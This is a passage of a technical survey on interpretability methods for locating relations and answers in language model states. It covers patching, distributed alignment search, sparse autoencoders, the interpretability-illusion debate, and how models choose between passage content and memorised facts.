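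The layer numbers don't transfer reliably between tasks. In the tasks with groups of entities, the last layer before retrieval in Llama-3.1-70B was 35. In the stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has the same number of layers, still held a pointer at layer 52. The two experiments used different prompts and patched different numbers of tokens, so it's unclear why the layers differ. Researchers who want to know where a model retrieves Ann's birthplace therefore need to run the missing-word test on the passages about Ann.

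## Narrowing a layer down to the directions the model uses

Whole-state patching replaces everything that a state contains. Just before the model retrieves Ann's birthplace, the final position may hold the relation, a pointer to the answer and traces of the question's wording in the same 4,096 numbers. To separate them, researchers vary one at a time, find the directions in which the state changes, and patch only those directions.

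A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the state $h$ extends along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write a patch along one direction as

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\, v.$$

The patched state matches the source along $v$ and the target in every perpendicular direction. The same method works for a subspace spanned by several directions, but the hard part is finding the right ones.

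### Averaging differences between pairs

The simplest method is to subtract states and average the results. Suppose there are $n$ constant-answer pairs, in which one question asks where a person works and the other asks where a person was born. The difference of means is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{works}} - h_i^{\text{born}}\right).$$

The answer is the same within each pair, so its contribution should cancel. Names and clause positions differ within a pair, but they cancel in the average if the dataset is balanced. With 400 independent pairs, the random variation in the average is about one twentieth as large as in a single pair. Pairs with the same relation but different answers give the direction that distinguishes one answer from another, such as Oslo from Lima. Four relations have only three independent differences, so a relation subspace found this way has at most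 three dimensions.

Researchers can then add $d$ to the model's state as it processes a prompt that asks where Ann was born. If the model instead answers with the workplace that the same passage gives for her, $d$ carries the relation. Feng and Steinhardt used vectors of this kind to swap the binding tags of two countries.

The average keeps everything that differs systematically between the two groups, including question wording if it doesn't vary within each group. The method also compares the states without using the output, so part of $d$ may have no effect on later layers.

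### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the output to find the subspace. It looks for directions whose swap makes the model give a predicted answer. Grant and colleagues describe the version with a linear map. An invertible matrix $W$ expresses the state in new coordinates, and a diagonal matrix $D$, with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros for the rest, selects which to take from the source:

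$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The training adjusts $W$ and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. For each of $N$ pairs, researchers work out the answer $c_k$ that the model should give to prompt $x_k$ after the swap. They then minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, \hat{h}_k\big).$$

The four-city pair from earlier could train three different subspaces. The label would be "Lima" for the relation, "Rome" for the position and "Oslo" for the answer word. The training data should also include pairs in which both questions ask about the same relation, so that swapping the relation should change nothing. Otherwise, training would not penalize the subspace for picking up other information.

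Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that the search uses gradient descent because testing many possible alignments one by one would take a lot of computation. But even a single direction has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so the search can overfit a small dataset. Researchers also have to choose the number of dimensions in advance, except in Boundless DAS, a variant that learns it during training.

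### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits states into features without being told what to look for. It is a small network that researchers train on a large number of a model's states. In its basic form, it calculates the strength $f_i$ of each feature and then rebuilds the state from the features' directions $u_i$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i u_i.$$

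ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state and the second penalises using many features at once. There are usually far more features than numbers in the state, but only a few are active for any one token.

To swap a set $S$ of features, researchers can add

$$\sum_{i \in S}\big(f_i(h_{\text{source}}) - f_i(h_{\text{target}})\big)\,u_i$$

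to the target state. This leaves the autoencoder's error in place instead of replacing the state with an imperfect copy. The same autoencoder can serve many experiments, but nothing in its training guarantees a feature for "works in". The relation may be spread over several features, or the autoencoder may have missed it.

### A benchmark for the three kinds of features

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared DAS and SAEs with simpler alternatives in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The simpler of its two multiple-choice tasks uses questions about an object's colour like those of Wiegreffe and colleagues, with four options. Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. They used source prompts with a different order of options, different letters or both, so that swapping the position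 should give a different output from swapping the letter.

They tested five ways of choosing what to swap. DAS learned its own directions. Three others used a trained mask to select from the state's plain dimensions, its principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) or the features of publicly available SAEs. The fifth swapped the whole state. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the position of the answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

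| Method | Colours, Gemma-2 2B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | Science, Gemma-2 2B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 78 (93) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Plain dimensions | 56 (76) | 57 (66) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 65 (76) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| SAE features | 48 (57) | 56 (66) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Whole state | 43 (69) | 49 (69) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

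DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than plain dimensions. For the answer letter, swapping the whole state at the best layer was enough to give the predicted letter every time. Isolating a subspace helped more with the position, which shares the state with other information.

In another task, models recalled the country, continent or language of a city. When the country was swapped in Gemma-2, DAS averaged 57 per cent, plain dimensions 50 and SAE features 48. Half of the test questions asked about a different property from the one being swapped, so a method that changed every property could not score well.

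DAS has an advantage because it is trained to maximise the score the benchmark measures. The mask for the SAE features is trained for the same goal, but it can only choose from existing features. The result therefore counts against using SAEs to find a variable that researchers have already defined, but is weaker evidence about using them to discover unexpected ones. DAS failed to find a "carry the one" variable in Gemma-2's addition, though there may not have been one. It averaged 31 per cent and the other methods 30 to 33 per cent, which is chance level.

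The benchmark stayed open to new entries, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on the earlier results for such variables with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can align a network with any proposed algorithm. A high score from such a map would then reveal little about the network.

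### A grid of people and relations

None of the benchmark's tasks involves a passage that states several relations about several people. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied such passages in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each passage has three entities and four relations, so it contains twelve facts. This is one of their passages about cities, arranged as a table:

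| | 1: born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2: Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3: James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

The other four domains are countries (where products come from and go to), jobs, objects and personal relations such as spouse and boss. A program filled the tables with single-token words and turned them into templated sentences. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote these as short stories, 1,000 per domain.

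Every answer has two labels: the order in which the passage introduced its entity, and the order in which it introduced its relation. "Berlin" is (2, 2) because Gary is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation. The researchers took the state at each answer word in the passage and predicted the labels by partial least squares regression. For centred states $H$ and labels $Y$, this method first finds the unit vectors $w$ and $c$ that maximise

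$$\text{Cov}(Hw,\; Yc),$$

and then looks for further components in what is left. Principal component analysis, by contrast, looks for the largest variation in the states whatever the labels are.

The signal was strongest in layers 10 to 20 and peaked near layer 15, with 2 to 5 components. The fit was almost perfect but disappeared when the labels were random. Dai and colleagues plotted the states along the first two components and found a rough grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. Unevenly spaced labels, such as 1, 5, 30 and 100, worked nearly as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the states seem to encode order rather than exact numbers.

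Since these states come before the question, they can only record which fact each answer belongs to.

### Moving an answer between cells

A grid in a plot doesn't show that the model uses the grid, so the researchers tested whether it does by asking questions by example. For the passage above, the query would give "Brad to Houston" and then ask for Gary's counterpart, which is Berlin. The query never names the relation, so the model can't answer by finding similar words in the passage.

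In one experiment, they moved an answer's state across the plane of the first two components while keeping the query the same. For a point $p$ in the plane and a projection matrix $W$, the new state is

$$h^{*} = h + \alpha W^{\top}(p - Wh).$$

They repeated this for 10,000 points and for the answers in 50 passages. The plane divided into cells, one for each combination of entity and relation. The logit of "Berlin" was highest when its state lay in the cell for Gary and "lives in", and fell smoothly as the state moved away. In some domains, a few cells overlapped in two dimensions and did not appear separately. The study lists $\alpha$ as −0.4, but the formula moves a state towards $p$ only if $\alpha$ is positive, so the minus sign may be a misprint.

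The researchers also changed the query. They calculated the average step from one relation to the next within the subspace,

$$s_{j \to j+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(W h_{j+1}^{k} - W h_{j}^{k}\right),$$

and added $\alpha W^{\top} s$ to the state of the example answer. This is a difference of means restricted to the subspace. Moving "Houston" from relation 2 to relation 3 should change the answer from "Berlin" to "Chicago". In both models and all five domains, the logit of the original answer fell and that of the predicted answer rose. Changing the entity's index at the name in the query had the corresponding effect, as did changing either index at the final token.

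As a control, they disturbed the answers' states along random directions. This hardly changed accuracy, while disturbances within the subspace lowered it sharply, so the drop wasn't just the effect of any small disturbance. But a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model uses, which makes this control a weak test. A stronger one would use directions along which the states vary a lot for other reasons.

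The subspace was also useful when a model's answers were biased. In passages with a female CEO and a male nurse, Tulu-2-13B answered direct questions about gender correctly only about 56 per cent of the time. A projection trained on other entities identified the right person from the state at the gender word in 94 per cent of cases.

### Position, order or meaning

The relation index isn't just a token's position in the text. To test this, Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third entities while keeping the labels set by the first. Projections learned from the shuffled passages still predicted the labels in the original ones, and vice versa, explaining around 80% of the labels' variation ($R^2 \approx 0.8$). The results were also stable when the researchers removed some facts or put more text between mentions of the same entity.

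Another test concerned meaning and used passages that listed four jobs for each person, with the person's attitude changing after the first, second or third. In one version, Bob works as a coach and an editor but hates being a guard or a student. Within the subspace, jobs with similar relations to the person had similar states, and the point dividing the two groups moved with the change of attitude. In the published examples, a sentence always ends or turns after the second job, wherever the attitude changes, so sentence structure alone can't explain all three patterns.

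It is less clear whether the relation index represents order of introduction or the relation itself. In the published templates, passages in each domain introduce their relations in the same order. For example, relation 1 is always birthplace in the city passages, so a direction that represents "was born in" would predict the index just as well as one that represents "first relation". The shuffling keeps this link between relation and number, but introducing the relations in random order would break it.

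Transfer between domains is some evidence that the model indexes relations by order, because relation 1 means something different in each domain. A shorter version of *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* gives $R^2$ values typically between 0.45 and 0.8 for this transfer. But if each value averages the entity and relation indices, perfect transfer of the entity index alone would give 0.5, so only the higher values would support a shared relation index.

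Dai and colleagues improved the transfer by adding a translation vector for each cell, equal to the average difference between two domains for that cell. The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each vector moves the centre of its cell onto the centre of the cell's counterpart, which would improve the fit however the cells were arranged. They acknowledge that the vector may itself contain information about the indices.

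### How a patch can work through an unused direction

Patching a subspace can have exactly the predicted effect even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur in a state with only two numbers, $(a, b)$. Suppose $a$ is −1 for questions about birth and 1 for questions about work, but later layers ignore it. Those layers would switch to the workplace if $b$ were 1, but $b$ is always 0 on real prompts. The model must then be passing the relation along in some other way.

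The target state is $(-1, 0)$ and the source state is $(1, 0)$. There are several ways to patch one into the other:

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | $(1, 0)$ | None, because later layers ignore $a$ |
| Only $b$ | $(-1, 0)$ | None, because $b$ is the same in both states |
| The whole state | $(1, 0)$ | None |
| The diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 1)$ | Switches to the workplace |

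Along the diagonal, the two states differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2} \times (1,1)/\sqrt{2} = (1, 1)$ to the target. The patch thus turns a difference in $a$ into a change in $b$. DAS favors any direction that produces the right answer, so it would select this diagonal. A researcher would then conclude that the state carries the relation to later layers, although it does so only when patched.

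This is likely to happen inside a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP calculates 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, though the activations may still differ between prompts along many of them.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first in the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS once inside the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. At 100 per cent, the lead is gone, and above that the wrong name scores higher on average.

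| Location | Direction found by DAS | Without the ignored part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero, and patching everything had a small opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Later components use every part of the residual stream, so for this test the researchers removed the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads don't use.

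They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the most convincing evidence, because random weights can't have learned the order of the names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural states often vary partly in directions that don't affect the next step, so a valid direction can also have a part that has no effect on that step. Finding a weaker effect after removing that part would then not be evidence against the direction.

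Their main example is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is again $x$. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that the output ignores, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ remained, and patching along it gave only 1.8.

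This depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patch formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives a patched state of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the objection, which Wu and colleagues expected it to strengthen. The rescaled test still isn't much use in this network, because the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the same remainder and also passes. A network with a single output has only one direction that matters. GPT-2's MLP has 768 such directions, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

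The dispute is also about what counts as a normal route. In the small network, rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the faithful one, so whether a direction counts as unused depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components.

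Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. The patch inside the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues consider such a partial effect important because several components may contribute to the answer. Both positions are reasonable, but Wu and colleagues are asking whether one location determines the answer, while Makelov and colleagues are asking whether it contributes.

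A stronger objection applies to Makelov and colleagues' experiment on changing recalled facts in GPT-2 XL. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so each direction only had to produce one particular answer. Their experiments on names don't have this problem, since they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The two groups agree on where the model represents the order of the names. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that gave the predicted answer in 70 per cent of cases. They found almost nothing in the MLPs.

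### Checking a relation or answer direction

For Ann, the residual stream is a better place to search than the inside of an MLP, because everything earlier layers send forward at a token passes through it. As with probes, the test data should contain new people and wordings.

A whole-state patch is also a useful comparison for the subspace patch. At a layer where the final position holds the relation but not yet a pointer or the answer, both patches should make the model answer "Lima" in the four-city pair. If only the subspace patch does, a plausible reason is that the subspace includes a direction the model doesn't normally use. At later layers, the comparison is less informative because the whole state may also carry the answer word "Oslo".

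The direction should also separate natural states by relation and affect the components that use the relation. Makelov and colleagues checked the second point by calculating the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS had found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. In the Ann example, the equivalent heads would be those that attend to the correct city.

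Directions from averaged differences or partial least squares are less exposed to the illusion. Researchers choose them without looking at the output, so the choice doesn't favor combining an ignored direction with an unused one. Changing a state along these directions can still push it outside its natural range, especially if researchers multiply the change by a large $\alpha$.

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent this during the search by adding a term to the training of Boundless DAS that penalises differences between patched and natural states. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the differences without making the swaps less accurate. In small synthetic tasks, a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions being swapped also made the swaps work better on unfamiliar data.

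## Testing the result on familiar names, new wordings and natural passages

Suppose measurements on the passages about Ann locate the relation at layers 14 to 16 of a 32-layer model and the answer from layer 20 onwards. The model could use these layers in the same way for reading in general, or only for short sentences about an unknown person and four cities. Researchers can test this by changing the unfamiliar name, the wording and the artificial passage, which the template held fixed, and repeating the measurements.

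### Familiar names

If Marie Curie takes Ann's place, the model can get her birthplace from the passage or from what it learned in training. Suppose the target passage says that Marie Curie was born in Lima, works in Oslo, studied in Rome and lives in Cairo, and the target question asks where she lives. The source question asks where she was born, and the third clause of the source passage gives the answer, Oslo. Patching the final position at one of the relation layers then has five informative outcomes.

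| Output | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lima | The relation transferred, and the model read the answer in the target passage |
| Warsaw | The relation transferred, and the model recalled the answer |
| Rome | The position of the answer transferred |
| Oslo | The answer word transferred |
| Cairo | Nothing that affected the output transferred |

The result for Ann passes this test if "Lima" dominates at the same layers as before. If "Warsaw" dominates, the relation is still at those layers, but the model no longer takes the answer from the passage, so the answer layers need a separate check. The result fails if the peak moves several layers or disappears. Researchers should also report how often the unpatched model answers from memory, because filtering removes those prompts. The experiments with synthetic names showed that familiar names can change accuracy even without a conflict.

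In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of conflict with prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the word from the prompt ("Google") above the true one ("Apple"). The logit lens showed a clear gap between the two words' logits only after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention contributed more to this gap than the MLPs did.

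Two heads near the end of the model raised the true answer's chances indirectly, by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to that word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of these results and then changed the template. The original prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, so a model can complete it by copying. They replaced the repeated part with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The share of true answers in GPT-2 small rose from 5.0 to 49.8 per cent, about as much as it had after the change to the heads. The two sets of prompts were filtered differently, but that is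 unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

They also found that the data leaked answers. Over half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and many product names contain the maker's name, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Ortu and colleagues had concluded that early layers encode the true answer at the subject's tokens, but this signal was missing in prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely reveals the answer. The leak had produced a false result about where the model holds the answer.

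The influential heads were also harder to find in a larger model. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the heads that seemed most important raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

### How the wording decides between passage and memory

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital in this format. It preferred the true capital in 95 per cent of cases when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, and in 71 per cent when "Of course" was left out. Repeating the sentence therefore favoured memory in Qwen3-14B, whereas it had favoured the passage in GPT-2 small, so no single wording is neutral for all models.

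The text around the false statement also affected the answers. Replacing the statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models answer from the prompt more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Inserting a similar amount of text about plant cells had no consistent effect, raising the share of answers from the prompt from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia-2.8B but lowering it by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral base model. Filler had hardly changed the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but their passages did not contradict anything the model had learned.

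Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the models for the facts without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote any of the books, so they followed the prompt on those questions because they lacked the relevant knowledge. The test with Marie Curie needs the same check, because a name is familiar only if the model can answer the question without the passage.

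The answers varied, but in every model family the logit lens showed a clear preference for one of the two capitals only in the second half of the network. If the choice between passage and memory happens that late, the relation layers should be the same for Marie Curie as for Ann. However, none of these experiments traced the relation separately, and the logit lens can miss a decision that an earlier layer represents in another form.

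An experiment in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) suggests that such earlier information exists. The researchers used pairs of sentences that mention the same wrong answer. In one pair, the first sentence places Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas (it is in Antarctica), and the second mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The researchers took the difference between the model's states for the two kinds of sentence and averaged it over 27 relations. They then multiplied this vector by 30 and added it to the state at the wrong answer in the passage.

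In Gemma2-2B, adding the vector at layer 6 of 26 made the model give the true answer to 66 per cent of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Without the vector, it almost always gave the passage's answer. The state at the answer word in the passage can therefore influence which answer the model gives, many layers before the final position shows a preference. These prompts put the question before the passage, but results were similar with the order reversed.

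Subtracting the vector made the model copy words from sentences it would otherwise have ignored. Farahani and colleagues call copying easier to induce than recall because it took a tenth of the strength and worked at several token positions. But attempts to induce copying did not succeed more often, and the best result for Gemma2-2B on PopQA was 34 per cent.

### New words for the same fact

"What is Ann's birthplace?" asks for the same fact as "Where was Ann born?" in different words. "What is Ann's workplace?" asks for another fact in almost the same words. For each kind of change, researchers can measure how far the final-position state moves at every layer. In the ideal case, the states would change as follows:

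| Change to the prompt | Relation layers | Answer layers |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same relation and answer | Little | Little |
| New relation, same answer | Much | Little |
| New answer, same relation | Little | Much |

The supposed relation layers fail the test if rewording the question moves their state as much as changing the relation does. These movements should be compared at the same layer, because states have different lengths at different layers. Patching from a reworded source prompt should also transfer the relation about as often as patching from the original. ORION's mixed dataset included a similar test, and the question still transferred.

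Adding one word to the passage can also change the fact it states. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still answered "London" about as often as before. In the largest, the share of such answers fell by 42 percentage points. A model that copies the city even when the statement is negated is poorly suited to experiments on reading.

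*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) compared new wordings with new meanings, using short questions and sentences without a passage. The dataset has 1,400 groups, each with one original, 20 paraphrases and 20 changes of meaning. One paraphrase of "What is the official language of France?" is "Which language holds official status in France?" Half of the changes of meaning stay close to the original topic ("What is the national currency of France?"), and the other half move to a different topic ("What is the longest river in South America?").

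For each group and layer, they looked for directions in which new meanings move the final-token state a lot and paraphrases move it little. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a variant's state and the original's, and let $S$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ over the paraphrases or the changes of meaning. For a vector $v$ of length 1, they maximised

$$\frac{v^{\top} S_{\text{meaning}}\, v}{v^{\top} S_{\text{paraphrase}}\, v + \epsilon},$$

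where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The best directions form what they call the invariant part of the state. They used half of the variants to find the directions and the other half to test them.

They replaced either the invariant part or the remainder with its counterpart from another prompt, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The table gives the range of divergences over nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

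| Source of the inserted part | Invariant part replaced | Remainder replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Different meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Another group | 0.974–0.986 | 0.014–0.105 |

As expected, replacing the invariant part with one from a paraphrase has a small effect, and replacing it with one from a question with a new meaning has an effect roughly eight to ten times larger. Similar wording can't easily explain this, because in the example the question about currency looks more like the original than the paraphrase does. The result for the remainder is less clear. Replacing it with a paraphrase's remainder should have almost no effect, but this changes the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part with the paraphrase's. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may still contain some of the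 meaning.

The separation was strongest in the middle to late layers. This is weak evidence about where a model represents a relation, because changing the question from language to currency also changes the answer from French to the euro. Replacing part of the final token's state also generally has more effect in later layers, even when that part is the remainder. Each group has its own directions, which come from only ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning, and the researchers have not tested long inputs. A version for reading comprehension would need to include some changes of meaning that leave the answer the same.

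### Carrying a new name from one question to another

*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* separates the effect of a new name from the effect of a new question, using facts the model recalls from memory instead of reading in a passage. Each block of data combines two name replacements with two relations and their six question wordings. In one block, the software SLIB is replaced with JDeveloper, and the questions ask for its developer (Oracle Corporation) or its programming language (Java).

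The researchers recorded how the new name, JDeveloper, changed the model's states in two questions about the programming language. They then added this change halfway through the model's layers while the model processed a question about the developer of SLIB. If the change carried over perfectly, Oracle's lead over Java would shift as much as it does when the question names JDeveloper. The error is the difference between the observed shift and this expected shift, and the baseline is the error from assuming no shift.

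On 35 blocks, the transferred change removed 45 per cent of the baseline error in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 49 per cent in a Llama model with 1 billion and 22 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma normally receives a special token at the start of every text, but this format left it out. Restoring it raised Gemma's figure to between 58 and 68 per cent across three sets of blocks. A formatting detail unrelated to the question can therefore more than double an effect.

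A new name could shift both questions towards Oracle, or shift each question towards its own correct answer. To separate these, let $\delta_1$ be the change in Oracle's lead over Java in the developer question, and $\delta_2$ the change in Java's lead over Oracle in the language question. Then

$$s = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_2}{2}.$$

Only $s$ depends on the relation. For example, if both questions shift towards Oracle by 2, then $\delta_1 = 2$ and $\delta_2 = -2$, so $s = 0$ and $h = 2$. If each shifts towards its own answer by 2, then $s = 2$ and $h = 0$.

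In the small models without the starting token, the transferred change reproduced mainly $h$. It reduced the error in $s$ by 8.7 per cent in the Qwen model but increased it by 11.4 per cent in the Llama model, even though the Llama model's overall error fell by almost half. Measuring only the overall error would therefore overstate how well the transfer preserves the relation. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the error in $s$ fell by 50.2 per cent.

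Another experiment took the change from neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X." and added it to both questions. This reduced the error in $s$ in 60 to 83 of 99 blocks, depending on the model. Since both questions received the same information, the difference between their answers must have come from the questions themselves. This fits the order found for recalled facts, in which later layers combine information about the entity with the relation.

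The study is a limited test of wording because each new relation also comes with a new wording. It also measures the probabilities of listed answers rather than the text a model would write. When the models generated text freely after a transfer, their answer matched the one they gave with the real new name in only 5 to 23 per cent of cases.

With a passage about Ann, this test would make sense only from the question onwards, because passage states don't depend on the question. A change recorded in those states would carry over perfectly even if the model never used it.

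Circuits stayed stable under rewording in some studies but not in others. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different templates of the same grammatical task.

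The direction of patching can also matter. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that also worked in other templates and naturalistic sentences. States from the other templates worked in the simplest one, but not the other way around. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions between the old and new wordings.

### Circuits for extractive question answering

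In extractive question answering, the answer consists of words from a document. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that models use for this task and then tested them on existing collections of questions.

They started with 1,000 factual questions and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a passage for each. To make a model answer from the passage, they replaced the true answer in it with a similar one. For example, one passage said that Beats Music belonged to Netflix instead of Apple. To make the model answer from memory, they replaced the answer in the passage with a dash. They tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, and ran some further tests on Llama-3-70B.

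To find the circuit, they took one attention head, attention layer or MLP at a time and replaced its output at the final position with its output on a corrupted prompt that had an unrelated subject and answer. Like Variengien and Winsor in their study of single heads, they changed only the component's direct contribution to the logits. A component's score was 1 minus the new probability of the model's original answer. They ranked the components by average score and added them to the circuit in that order until replacing all the circuit's components together reached a chosen score.

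When the models answered from the passage, replacing about ten heads was enough for a score above 0.95, meaning the answer's probability fell below 0.05 on average. When they answered from memory, a relatively high score required replacing more than 30. MLPs also mattered more for answers from memory. For answers from the passage, they had little direct effect in Vicuna and Phi-3, but the last MLP of Llama-3-8B scored 0.9 by itself.

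Basu and colleagues conclude that the two circuits overlap little, but in their lists for Llama-3-8B, 6 of the 14 heads in the passage circuit are also among the 83 in the memory circuit, where chance would predict about one. The two circuits also differ both in where the answer comes from and in whether the passage contains it, because the passages for the memory circuit have a dash in place of the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when a model answers from memory even though it could read an answer in the passage.

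The passage circuit generalised to other data. Disabling its direct connections to the output reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 84 to 12 per cent. NQ-Swap consists of real search queries with Wikipedia passages in which another answer replaces the original. Disabling the circuit also reduced accuracy more than disabling a random circuit on Natural Questions, which has the unaltered passages, and on HotpotQA, whose questions often require several facts. For questions about countries, capitals and languages, nearly the same heads ranked highest.

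The circuit passes the test on natural text, but this result applies to the components that write the answer, not to the relation. The corrupted prompt changes the subject and the answer together, and the score counts only direct effects on the output. A head that helps identify the relation and passes that information to later layers would therefore not appear in this circuit.

### One head that points to the source

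Some heads in the passage circuit attended almost entirely to the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used one such head per model to find the source of an answer. For each word the model generates, their method selects the sentence the head attends to most strongly, then ranks the selected sentences. In Vicuna, they used head 30 in layer 18.

They compared the single head with four other ways of finding the source: asking the model for it along with the answer, asking in a second prompt, searching for the most similar sentence, and using a method based on gradients. The head identified the source more accurately than all four on NQ-Swap and Natural Questions. On HotpotQA questions that need at most one step between facts, its F1 score was about 20 per cent higher than theirs.

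On HotpotQA, the F1 score in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.59 for questions with one step to 0.43 for those with five. For comparisons with a yes-or-no answer, where a head that finds words to copy has little to attend to, the score was only 0.14. It rose to 0.48 when the model also had to give supporting words from the passage.

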